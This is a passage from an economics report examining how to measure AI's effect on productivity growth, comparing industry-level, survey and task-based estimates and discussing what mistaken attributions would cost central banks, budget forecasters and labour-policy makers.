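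Economists also disagree about which industries and firms use AI most. Some measures score the tasks that AI could do, and others record whether firms say they use it. By the Census measure, real estate was AI-intensive in 2022 and finance was not, though executives expect finance to be among the industries that benefit most. In the CSIS study of labour hoarding, none of six exposure measures predicted productivity gains up to 2024, but economists at the Kansas City Fed found faster growth where more firms use AI. An economist can find a ranking that supports almost any view, so studies should report results for every available ranking.

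Errors in ranking industries by AI use usually make a real effect look smaller. Suppose AI raises only heavy users' growth, by 1 point, but a fifth of the industries labelled heavy users are really light users and a tenth of those labelled light users are really heavy users. The group labelled heavy then gains 0.8 points on average and the group labelled light gains 0.1, so the measured gap is 0.7 points. Finding no gap is therefore weaker evidence against an AI effect when the ranking is poor.

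### Why the gap is not the national effect

As with Stiroh's test for computers, even a perfect comparison would measure only AI's relative effect. Suppose heavy users produce 30 percent of output and AI raises their productivity growth by one percentage point more than everyone else's. The four economies below all have this gap, but AI's effect on national growth differs in each.

| What AI does to the other industries | Effect on heavy users | Effect on light users | Gap | Effect on national growth |
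|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Helps them too, through better software and shared know-how | +1.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Takes their customers, leaving them with idle staff | +0.7 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Takes their investment money and electricity | +0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

In each case

effect on national growth = heavy users' share of output × gap + effect on light users

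Difference-in-differences estimates the gap but not the last term. The year effect includes any effect AI has on all industries equally, along with the business cycle. Economists who multiply the gap by heavy users' share of output and call the result AI's contribution are assuming the last term is zero.

The third case could well apply to firms. Baslandze and colleagues found that the gains from AI came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from lower costs. If a bank uses AI to design better loans and attracts customers from a rival, a comparison of the two banks shows a large gain, but part of that gain is the rival's loss.

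The formula gives a wide range of answers for the 2.15-point gap in TFP growth from the Bureau of Economic Analysis study. If heavy users produced 30 percent of output and AI had no effect on light users, the gap would add about 0.6 points to national TFP growth. But light users' TFP growth fell by 0.9 points after 2021. If AI caused about three-quarters of that fall, its national effect would be zero. If light users' TFP growth would have been half a point lower without AI, the national effect would be about 1.1 points. The post-pandemic recovery is a much more likely cause of the fall than AI, but the regression can't rule out either case. Economists have to estimate AI's effect on light users another way, such as with a model of how industries compete and buy from one another, and their estimate of the national effect then depends on that model.

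## Can AI's effect be added up from tasks and records of use?

Comparisons between industries show how much better heavy users of AI do than the rest, but they leave out any effect AI has on all industries alike. Economists can also estimate how much of the economy's work AI helps with and how much it saves on that work, then multiply the two. This doesn't require official productivity figures, so they can produce an estimate within weeks. Published estimates range from less than 0.1 to about 2 percentage points of extra growth a year.

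### The share of work times the saving

Suppose American firms spend 2 percent of national income on wages for people who answer customers' questions, and AI lets them do the same work with a quarter fewer hours. The firms save 0.5 percent of national income. If the people they no longer need produce as much elsewhere as they used to earn, national output rises by 0.5 percent. The economist Charles Hulten proved the general rule in 1978, and economists call it Hulten's theorem:

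gain in TFP = share of GDP spent on the affected work × proportional saving on that work

The theorem holds only if markets are competitive, so that an hour of work is worth its wage wherever people do it. If the released staff sit idle, the economy gains nothing. The saving also has to be small, because a large one changes prices and demand for the work, and the initial share is then no longer the right weight. The theorem also covers only cheaper ways of making the same things.

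Economists estimate AI's effect on output per hour using the share of wages or working time instead of the share of GDP. If AI saves 1 percent of all labour, and labour earns 60 percent of income, TFP rises by 0.6 percent. Output per hour rises by the full 1 percent once firms have added equipment to match.

### From hours of use to percentage points

*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) describes a national survey that the three economists have run every quarter since August 2024. It asks workers who used generative AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) gives the first answers, from November 2024. Users reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including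 nonusers, the saving was 1.4 percent. Using a standard model of production, the economists estimated that this raised productivity by 1.1 percent, about four-fifths of the time saved. Quality Digest reports an update from early 2025 that put the time saved at 1.6 percent of hours and the productivity gain at up to 1.3 percent.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 American workers used generative AI in 6.3 percent of their hours and saved 2.2 percent of all hours. Taking four-fifths of that saving gives a productivity gain of about 1.7 percent. AI would then have added about 0.5 points a year on average over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release. The 1.7 percent total is more than three times Furman's guess of half a point.

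The average combines a faster early rise in the saving with a slower recent one. In the same series, the saving was 1.6 percent in late 2024, which means a gain of about 1.3 percent in the first two years, or 0.6 points a year. Since then the saving has risen by only 0.6 points in about a year and a half, which adds roughly 0.3 points a year to growth. AI stops adding to growth once the saving stops rising.

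The Economist made a similar calculation in February 2026 in *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The share of working hours that involved generative AI had risen from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent by mid-2025. Multiplying that rise of 1.6 percentage points by a gain of 15 to 30 percent on each of those hours gives 0.25 to 0.5 points of extra productivity growth, which The Economist called "almost certainly too generous". A year later the share was 6.3 percent, so the same calculation would give only 0.1 to 0.2 points for that year. This method misses any improvement in what AI achieves in an hour. It also handles AI agents badly, since a worker may spend ten minutes instructing a program that then works alone all afternoon.

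### The low estimate and the high ones

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, which looks ahead ten years instead of measuring use so far. The 2024 working paper estimates that AI could do or help with 19.9 percent of the economy's tasks, and that firms would find it worth the cost in only 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments with call-centre staff and writers found an average saving of 27 percent. Multiplying the 4.6 percent by that saving and by labour's 57 percent share of costs gives a TFP gain of 0.71 percent over the decade. Acemoglu then cut the figure to 0.55 percent, because AI learns less easily where there is no clear measure of success, as in much medical diagnosis. The published version puts the ceiling at 0.66 percent. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity*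 (2025) reports that in October 2026 Acemoglu said AI agents had arrived sooner than expected, but that firms were still slow to adopt them in production.

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, got a much higher estimate from records of their employer, Anthropic. They had Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional working alone and how long it took with Claude's help. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent. They matched the tasks to a government list of what each occupation does, weighted each by its share of the national wage bill, and counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample. In what they described as an exercise rather than a forecast, they assumed that all American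 workers adopt the tools over ten years and that the tools never improve, and got 1.8 percentage points of extra growth in output per hour each year.

Two months later Anthropic (2026) corrected the estimate for tasks that Claude failed to complete. Claude succeeded at roughly two-thirds of the tasks in its chat service, so the company multiplied the time saved on each task by that task's success rate. This lowered the estimate to 1.2 points a year, or to 1.0 using records from businesses that connect Claude to their own software.

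The highest estimate is based on an experiment. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks to do with one of 13 AI models or without AI. AI raised their earnings per minute by 81 percent, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8 percent. Merali projected that trend five years ahead to get a productivity gain of 175 percent, then put that figure into Acemoglu's formula without the 23 percent cut, arguing that AI is cheap to run.

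| Estimate | Share of work | Gain on that work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 inputs | 4.6% of tasks | 27% of labour cost saved | TFP up 0.7% in ten years |
| Bick and colleagues, November 2024 | 1.3% to 5.4% of hours | 33% more output per assisted hour | Productivity up 1.1% so far |
| The Economist | A rise of 1.6 points in hours | 15% to 30% | 0.25 to 0.5 points in one year |
| Tamkin and McCrory | About 11% of wages (implied) | 80% of time saved | 1.8 points a year for ten years |
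| Anthropic, corrected for failures | The same | Time saved × success rate | 1.0 to 1.2 points a year |
| Merali | 19.9% of tasks | 175% more output | TFP up 20% in ten years |

The 11 percent is worked out backwards from the result. Tamkin and McCrory measure each gain as a logarithm, so a task that takes a fifth of the time counts as a gain of 1.61. Ten years at 1.8 points a year is 18 points, and 18 divided by 1.61 is about 11.

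### Which input causes the spread

Swapping inputs between the low estimate and Anthropic's first one shows why they differ. Each cell gives the extra annual growth in output per hour over ten years, in percentage points.

| Share of work affected | AI saves 27 percent | AI saves 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 percent | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| 11 percent | 0.30 | 1.8 |

Changing the share of work multiplies the estimate by about 2.4, while changing the time saved multiplies it by six, so economists disagree mainly about how much time AI saves when people use it.

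Some of that sixfold difference comes only from how a saving is expressed. Work that takes 80 percent less time is five times as fast, or 400 percent more productive, and its logarithmic gain is 161 percent. These measures nearly agree for savings of a few percent but differ widely for large ones, which is why Hulten's theorem covers only small changes. Merali's 20 percent comes from entering a productivity gain of 175 percent where the formula calls for the share of cost saved, which can't exceed 100 percent. A productivity gain of 175 percent means 64 percent less time. Entering 64 percent gives 7 percent over the decade, and using the logarithmic gain gives 11.

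The share of work is also uncertain. When Anthropic repeated its calculation on a million conversations, it again got 1.8 points, but only after leaving out every task that made up less than 0.02 percent of the sample. The company chose that cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result, so the match does not independently confirm that result. Including the rarer tasks would have given about 5 points a year.

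The pace of adoption is an assumption too. If American firms took twenty years to adopt the tools instead of ten, every annual figure from Tamkin and McCrory would halve.

### What the experiments measured

Experiments are the best evidence of how much AI saves on a task. Fruits and Stout (2026) review the main ones in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, written for a think tank that is sceptical of AI regulation.

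| Work | Who took part | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professional writing | 453 professionals, assigned at random | 40% less time, quality up 18% |
| Customer support | Staff of a large American company | 15% more problems solved per hour; 36% more among the least skilled fifth |
| A set coding task | Users of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot | 56% less time |
| Coding on the job | Nearly 5,000 developers, in three field trials | 26% more tasks a week |
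| Legal assignments | Law students, assigned at random | Work done 50% to 130% faster |

Gains tend to be smaller in real jobs than in controlled studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments. With 11 percent of work affected, gains of 15 to 30 percent would add roughly 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year. Most private forecasts range from 0.1 to 0.3 points, according to *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026), a research note from the Canadian bank BMO.

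Measured gains also depend on which tasks researchers choose. In an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, AI improved consultants' work on most tasks but made it worse on one just beyond the model's abilities, because they trusted plausible wrong answers. Merali's participants gained 83 cents a minute on analysis and writing, but only a statistically insignificant 18 cents on work that needed several steps in other programs. But they had only a simple chat window, and today's agents can operate those programs.

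People don't always do better work when they use better models. In the same experiment, the strongest models working alone earned grades above 6 out of 7. People using them averaged about 4.35, no better than people using weak models, apparently because they edited good answers into worse ones. A forecast could therefore be too high if it assumes that workers will improve as much as the models they use, or too low if it assumes that people will always stay involved.

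In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own work, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Beforehand they had predicted that AI would save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved 20 percent.

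Sixteen programmers who know their own code unusually well are a poor guide to the whole economy, and AI tools have improved enormously since the first trial. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published its first results the following February. Programmers from the original group now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considered these figures unreliable and redesigned the study, because some programmers refused to join if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most, and the true saving was probably larger. As AI improves, researchers will find it harder to recruit people willing to work without it.

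### Where the saved time goes

Saved time raises output only if workers use it to produce more, and the St. Louis Fed points out that people whose employers don't know they use AI can easily take the saved time as leisure instead. If workers took half the time saved in mid-2026 as leisure, the gain of 1.7 percent would shrink to about 0.9 percent.

Records from Denmark suggest that the savings had changed little about people's jobs by 2024. Two economists linked a survey on ChatGPT use to official records for workers in 11 occupations that AI can help with, and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours. Workers could still have produced more in the same hours for the same pay, but the result is hard to reconcile with large gains.

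Users may also spend time after a chat verifying or correcting what Claude wrote, and Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that the chat record does not show this time. Someone may save an hour on a first draft and then spend forty minutes finding the errors. If a colleague has to find them instead, the survey records the hour saved but not the forty minutes lost.

Even when AI saves time on some tasks, the tasks it doesn't speed up can become bottlenecks that limit the overall gain. Suppose a home inspector spends two and a half hours visiting each house and two and a half writing the report. If AI makes writing five times as fast, a house takes three hours instead of five, and the inspector can do 67 percent more houses. The basic method gives 124 percent, because it assumes that the inspector still spends half the week writing and that extra reports can partly replace extra visits. To allow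 for bottlenecks, Anthropic repeated its calculation assuming that people cannot easily replace one part of a job with another. That roughly halved the original 1.8 points, and adding the correction for failed tasks brought it to 0.8 points for chat users and 0.6 for businesses. When the company assumed that workers could easily shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, it got 2.2 to 2.6 points.

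### Self-reports and company logs

Workers in the survey answered almost the same question that METR's programmers got wrong. The programmers misjudged AI's effect by about 39 percentage points, and if workers in general made errors that large, the hours saved in the survey could be imaginary. Some workers probably did save time, since the customer-support and coding trials counted finished work and still found gains. But the survey can't separate them from those who only felt faster. The order of the questions also matters, and the economists revised their 2024 results after changing it.

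Usage logs don't rely on people's memories, but they have other problems. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual hours. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, which is respectable given that Claude saw only a title and a short description. But the test covered only software, and only how long work takes without AI. Nobody checked the times with AI, which matter just as much to the estimated 80 percent time saving. The correction for failed tasks also relies on Claude's judgment of whether each task succeeded.

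People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. A user who knows that it is bad at a certain kind of spreadsheet will not ask it for one, so the logs overrepresent the tasks it does well. Claude's users are also unrepresentative of the workforce. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), about 30 percent of the users surveyed had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Weighting by the national wage bill corrects for the mix of occupations, but the accountants who use Claude may still be the ones with the most to gain. According to the same report, chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, now that agents do much of the work.

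BMO adds that Anthropic has a vested interest in a high figure, which is a good reason for others to repeat the calculation. However, Anthropic published the corrections that cut its estimate by a third or more, and it releases much of the underlying data.

### What the sum leaves out

Most of these errors make estimates too high, but adding up tasks can also make them too low. The calculation estimates how much cheaper each task on a fixed list of existing tasks becomes, so it cannot include a product that nobody makes yet. If AI helps a chemist find a new drug, the saving on the chemist's wages is far smaller than the value of the drug. New products were a main source of the gains in the survey of executives.

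Task-based estimates leave out reorganisation for the same reason. A list of tasks from a steam-powered factory would not have included the new layouts that later brought the larger gains from electric motors. Tamkin and McCrory say their own estimate leaves out both reorganisation and any speeding up of science. The size of any gain from faster invention is unknown, so a task-based estimate, whether high or low, cannot serve as a limit on AI's long-run effect.

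### Quick, but only a prediction

The main advantage of these sources is speed. Anthropic collected its million conversations in the third week of November 2025 and published its results on 15 January, eight weeks later. The survey of workers comes out every quarter, while detailed growth accounts for industries take a year or more. Central banks have no better source for judging whether AI use is growing faster this quarter.

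However, all these estimates predict growth from other facts rather than observe it. The worked example would still give a gain of 1.7 percent if American output per hour had fallen every year since 2022, because the calculation uses no output figures.

Economists could test the predictions against industry data, but so far the predicted differences between industries are mostly too small to detect. In November 2024, workers in information services reported saving 2.6 percent of their hours, and those in leisure and accommodation reported saving 0.6 percent. That two-point gap built up over about two years, so productivity should have grown about one point a year faster in information services. The Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 1.7 points or more.

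The estimates are more useful for checking bold claims. If the use of AI had added one point a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT appeared, the total gain would be 3.5 percent by mid-2026. At the survey's rate for converting time saved into productivity, workers would have to be saving about 4.4 percent of their hours, twice what they report. In the information sector, output per worker grew by six extra points in a single year. That is more than twice the total time saving that the sector's workers had reported by late 2024, so staff finishing their own work sooner probably explains only a small part of the extra growth.

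## What does a late or wrong attribution cost policymakers?

Central banks, budget offices and lawmakers have to make decisions before economists can settle how much AI is adding to growth, and they can overestimate or underestimate its contribution.

| Decision | If they credit AI with a lasting gain that isn't there | If they miss a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Rates too low, faster inflation | Rates too high, fewer jobs |
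| Federal budget | More borrowing than planned | Tax rises or spending cuts that nobody needed |
| Help for displaced workers | Retraining for people who could have gone back to their old work | People run out of benefits while looking for jobs that no longer exist |
| Taxes on AI profits | Less revenue than promised | The public gets little of a large gain |
| Limits on AI development | Lawmakers reject a limit that would have cost little growth | Lawmakers adopt a limit without counting the growth it gives up |

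Some of these decisions depend mainly on how fast productivity is growing and how long that will last, so detecting the surge is nearly enough. Others make sense only if AI is the cause.

### What Greenspan saw in 1996

By September 1996 the American economy seemed close to its limits. The Federal Reserve's *Domestic Policy Directive of September 24, 1996* reported that unemployment had fallen to 5.1 percent in August. Laurence Meyer, who had joined the Fed's board that June, recalls in *Inside the FOMC* that many staff members expected workers to demand higher wages soon, which would push up inflation. The Fed usually responds to that risk by raising its short-term interest rate, then 5.25 percent, to make borrowing more expensive and slow spending. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, called a rise of at least a quarter of a percentage point virtually certain.

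The committee left the interest rate unchanged. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Holding Steady on Interest Rates, Fed Takes a Big Chance*, a leak to Reuters the week before had suggested that eight of the 12 regional Fed presidents wanted to raise it. With a presidential election weeks away, one bank economist complained that "politics won over economics".

Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, had another reason. Wages push up prices only when they grow faster than productivity:

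growth of wage cost per unit of output ≈ growth of hourly pay − growth of output per hour

If pay rises by 4 percent and output per hour by 1 percent, each unit costs about 3 percent more in wages, and firms have to raise prices or accept lower profits. If output per hour also rises by 4 percent, the wage cost per unit stays the same. Fed staff estimated trend productivity growth at 1 to 1.5 percent a year, but Greenspan thought it was higher.

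The transcripts that Anderson and Kliesen studied show how he came to that view. In December 1992 he told the committee that firms had bought computers for years without the software to use them well, and were now getting it. He cited Microsoft's share price and a breakfast with manufacturers. By December 1995 he was calling the official data "lousy". Profits were rising even though firms told him they could not raise prices. If pay is rising, prices are flat and profit margins are still widening, output per hour is probably growing faster than the statistics show.

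In 1996 Greenspan asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, to check the productivity figures industry by industry. They found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had been falling by about half a percent a year for two decades, which few people thought plausible. He later described this as the key research he used against colleagues who wanted to raise interest rates at once.

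The study supported his case less strongly than he claimed. If statisticians had understated productivity growth by the same amount every year since the 1970s, nothing new had happened to let unemployment fall further without inflation. The study did help his case in a narrower way, because the price indexes for services were the suspected source of the error. If those indexes rose too fast, true inflation was lower than reported.

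### Insight or luck?

Greenspan was right that productivity growth was picking up. At large companies in 1998, hourly pay rose 4 percent and output per hour rose 3.8 percent, so wage costs per unit rose only 0.2 percent. Inflation stayed between 1 and 2 percent from 1997 to early 1999. Private forecasters did not raise their estimates of trend productivity growth until 2000.

But he had begun making the argument three years before the surge, and in March 1993 he suspected that a pickup was "basically real". A committee that followed him then would have counted on gains that had not yet arrived.

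Low inflation had other causes. Axios' *Why the AI economy might not be 1990s redux* (2025) credits globalisation and demography as well as computers, and Greenspan told the committee in 1999 that foreign competition was holding prices down. In *New Economy Briefing*, Robert Gordon wondered whether unemployment could now fall further before inflation rose. If it could, that would have helped Greenspan whatever happened to productivity.

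Anderson and Kliesen call the policy a gamble that paid off handsomely, which seems fair. Greenspan had good grounds for doubting the official figures but much weaker grounds for believing a particular alternative. The gamble was reasonable because inflation was low, so he could wait a few months and raise rates later if he proved wrong. The Fed did raise its rate once, to 5.5 percent, in March 1997.

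Greenspan hardly needed to know that computers were the cause. The decision in September 1996 depended on how fast output per hour was growing, and a surge caused by better management would have justified the same choice. The cause mattered for judging whether the surge would last, but in May 1999 he admitted to the committee that he could not distinguish lasting gains from those of a boom until afterwards.

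By then his colleagues were using the same gains to argue for higher rates. Alfred Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, argued in 1999 that people who expect higher incomes borrow and spend before the extra output exists. Greenspan came to agree, because rising productivity had lifted expected profits, share prices and then spending. The Fed raised its rate from 4.75 percent in mid-1999 to 6.5 percent in May 2000. Three months later, Fed staff were forecasting that trend productivity growth would reach 3.75 percent in 2001, but a recession began in the spring of that year. Although everyone on the committee now accepted that productivity growth had risen, they still found it hard to set the rate.

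### The slowdown that officials missed

In the 1970s policymakers made the opposite mistake. American productivity growth slowed by 1.8 points a year after 1973, and officials went on assuming something close to the old trend. The effect on interest rates is easiest to see with a rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

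The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain without faster inflation, and it is negative in a slump. The first 2 is the neutral rate, the after-inflation interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy.

If officials overestimate the growth of the economy's capacity by one percentage point a year for five years, they will think the economy is 5 percent further below capacity than it is, and the rule will give an interest rate 2.5 points too low. With an error of 1.8 points a year, the full size of the slowdown, the rate would be 4.5 points too low after five years. Inflation would rise sharply while the rule still gave a low interest rate.

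In the early 2000s, Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, collected the estimates that officials had used in the 1970s. Interest rates in that decade look far lower than Taylor's rule would have set them using today's revised data, but close to the rule using the original estimates. Officials had thought the economy had a great deal of spare capacity, partly because they missed the productivity slowdown and partly because they were too optimistic about how low unemployment could go.

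There are rival explanations. White House tapes record President Nixon pressing the Fed chairman, Arthur Burns, to keep money loose. Anderson and Kliesen also cite Christina and David Romer, who argue that policymakers had adopted a worse theory of inflation than the one they used in the 1950s. Oil prices quadrupled as well. Orphanides's evidence doesn't rule out any of these explanations, but even a competent, independent committee using the same figures could have set rates much too low.

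The Fed needed only to detect the productivity slowdown, not to explain it, and economists never fully agreed on the cause. Even detection would have been slow, because with quarterly noise of 3 points, a 1.8-point fall in growth takes about 17 quarters to confirm. By then, overestimating the economy's capacity would by itself have put the interest rate given by Taylor's rule almost 4 points too low.

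Later officials were much quicker to worry. In February 2005, Yellen (2005), who then ran the San Francisco Fed, discussed concerns that a productivity slowdown could raise inflation. Productivity growth had been weak for just two quarters, at about 1.75 and 0.75 percent. A slowdown had begun around then, but two quarters of data could not have established it.

### The dispute at the Fed in 2026

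Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chairman in 2026, has argued much as Greenspan did. In a newspaper column published shortly before his selection, he called AI "a significant disinflationary force" (Levin, 2026, *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*). If AI lets the same workers produce more, the economy can grow faster without pushing up prices, and the Fed could keep interest rates lower. Warsh raised the same possibility in August in a speech at Jackson Hole, the Fed's annual conference. The Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth* (2026) welcomed the speech as a challenge to outdated assumptions.

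Many of his colleagues see AI raising prices. Building data centres takes chips, electronic components, electricity and copper, which other buyers also need. Computers and related equipment cost 9.7 percent more than a year earlier, according to Levin, partly because AI companies buy so much memory that less is left for personal devices. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson expects productivity gains to lower inflation only "in the future" and gave no date (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

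The Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point in September and held it at 3.75 to 4 percent in October. Forecasters expect another rise at the meeting on 8 and 9 December. In a November speech on AI, Warsh focused on its risks to jobs and share prices and did not mention inflation.

Greenspan's test can be run on today's figures. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4 percent and hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent more than consumer prices, so wage costs per unit of output rose 1.7 points more slowly than prices. This partly supports Warsh, since wages are clearly not driving inflation. But in the late 1990s slow growth in wage costs accompanied low inflation, whereas now the savings are going into corporate profits, which have risen much faster than output. Competition may yet force firms to pass the gains on, as Warsh expects.

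He also has less room for error than Greenspan had. Inflation has been above the Fed's 2 percent target for almost six years, so a mistaken bet on productivity would worsen an existing problem.

Jefferson also objected that if AI raises productivity growth permanently, firms will want to invest more, and their demand for funds will push interest rates up even if inflation falls. In Taylor's rule, that means a higher neutral rate. Suppose trend growth rises by one point and the neutral rate rises with it, from 2 to 3 percent. The rule changes the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, so inflation has to fall by more than two-thirds of a point for the rule to give a lower rate than before. Warsh's conclusion that AI permits lower rates therefore holds only if inflation falls substantially or the neutral rate hardly moves.

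The neutral rate also changes what happens if the Fed misses a surge. A Fed that fails to notice a one-point rise in trend growth sets the rate a point too low, because it uses the old neutral rate. It also underestimates capacity by one more point each year, which raises its rate by half a point a year:

error in the interest rate ≈ −1 + 0.5 × years since the rise

The policy rate is half a point too low after one year, about right after two, and half a point too high after three. The first effect of missing a boom could therefore be slightly higher inflation, and job losses would come later. This assumes that the neutral rate moves one for one with growth, which economists dispute.

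A modest AI effect would make little difference to interest rates for years. If AI adds 0.2 points a year, as Furman's guess implies, the same formula gives an initial error of 0.2 points, less than the Fed's usual quarter-point step. After five years the error would still be only 0.3 points, in the other direction. Effects too small for economists to detect quickly are mostly also too small to matter much for the Fed's next few meetings.

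The cause matters more in 2026 than it did in 1996 because AI is affecting demand as well as supply. The Fed might choose to wait if data centres are pushing up chip prices, which should ease when new memory factories open in 2027 and 2028, but it should not wait if spending is too strong everywhere. Knowing the cause of the productivity gain also helps predict how long it will last, since a gain from shedding surplus staff soon ends, while gains from AI could continue.

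Warsh has set up a task force to advise the Fed on these questions. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists its leaders as Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies; the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive. All three know the technology well, but they also have ties to companies that gain if the Fed expects an AI boom. Greenspan, by contrast, drew his impressions from a wide range of industries, most of which bought computers rather than sold them.

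### What a tenth of a point is worth

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, added a productivity adjustment for AI to its main projection for the first time. According to CSIS, the CBO estimates in its sensitivity analysis that a lasting 0.1-point change in productivity growth would change federal borrowing by about $300 billion over ten years. Faster growth lowers the deficit because it raises taxable income.

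A rough calculation gives a similar figure. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year leaves the economy about 1 percent larger after a decade. If GDP starts at about $32 trillion and grows by 4 percent a year, the extra income adds up to roughly $2.3 trillion. At a tax rate of 17.5 percent, the government would collect about $400 billion of that. One possible reason the CBO's figure is lower is that faster growth also tends to raise interest rates, as Jefferson argues, and the government has a large debt to refinance.

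The published estimates of AI's effect imply very different budgets. The table multiplies each estimate by the CBO's figure, which is only approximate for large changes.

| Estimate of AI's effect on output per hour | Points a year | Lower borrowing over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's 2024 inputs | 0.12 | $0.4 trillion |
| Furman's guess, if it continued | 0.2 | $0.6 trillion |
| Recent pace in the survey of workers | 0.3 | $0.9 trillion |
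| Anthropic, corrected for failed tasks | 1.0 to 1.2 | $3.0 to $3.6 trillion |

CSIS warns of the opposite error. If the recent rise in productivity growth proves temporary, the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more than expected, or $1.1 trillion more if only half of the rise reverses.

By the CBO's rule of thumb, CSIS's $2.2 trillion estimate corresponds to about 0.7 points of growth a year, so it applies only if the forecast counts that much of the pickup as permanent. A forecast that wrongly added 0.1 points for AI would be off by $300 billion. CSIS's estimate is better read as the cost to Congress of treating the whole pickup as permanent than as the probable error in the CBO's forecast.

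The second danger CSIS describes is more immediate. It says forecasters are counting on AI's gains to offset the drag from trade barriers and immigration restrictions. If the gains don't arrive, those policies will cost more than lawmakers expected.

Ignoring a real gain is also costly. If AI adds half a point a year to growth and Congress budgets for none of it, Congress will raise taxes or cut spending by up to $1.5 trillion more than it needs to. But it can correct that mistake by spending the extra revenue when it comes in. Taking back a tax cut or a benefit that voters have grown used to is much harder, so overestimating the gain is the more costly budget error.

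Budget forecasters need to know the growth rate, how long it is likely to last, and who receives the gain. Workers generally pay both income and payroll tax on wages, while companies can often deduct the cost of new equipment from their taxable profit. If the government collects 30 cents of each extra dollar of wages and 20 cents of each extra dollar of profit, an extra $100 billion of income yields $30 billion in tax if it all goes to workers and $20 billion if it all goes to shareholders. Workers' share of output is at a record low, so forecasters who use the tax yields of the 1990s boom could overestimate revenue.

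### Who gets help, and for what

High growth is a poor guide to whether workers need help. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes two of the scenarios Warsh set out in November. Growth runs above its long-run average in both, but the country stays close to full employment in one, while in the other AI replaces many workers and unemployment rises.

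Ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't depend on why a job disappeared. *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market*, from Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank concerned with inequality, argues that people will need support whether AI is destroying jobs or is only being blamed for the losses. Benefits typically replace less than half of a worker's pay and last up to 26 weeks. In August 2025, more than a quarter of unemployed people had been out of work for longer than that. Lawmakers could fix these shortcomings without first determining AI's role.

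The cause does matter for a programme meant only for people displaced by AI. One precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that paid for retraining and longer benefits if officials found that imports or offshoring had contributed to a layoff. An AI version would also require officials to judge each case. If a bank closed a call centre after buying a chatbot, while also losing customers and merging with a rival, officials would have no good way to tell which of the three caused the layoffs.

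The evidence at the time was inconclusive. Equitable Growth cites a Stanford finding that employment of young workers had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, but also work showing that unemployment among recent graduates was rising before chatbots appeared. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told a Senate committee in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026) that the workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones it helps. If so, an average gain can hide large losses for some groups.

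The cause of a layoff should also affect the kind of help a worker gets. A bookkeeper whose firm had too many staff can look for the same work elsewhere and mainly needs income in the meantime. If software now does the bookkeeping everywhere, she needs a new occupation. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed an AI Horizon Fund to pay for retraining, which suits the second case much better than the first. Waiting for proof of the cause would make the help come too late, because detailed industry figures for 2028 won't be available until about 2030, long after a 26-week benefit has run out.

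### Taxes and limits

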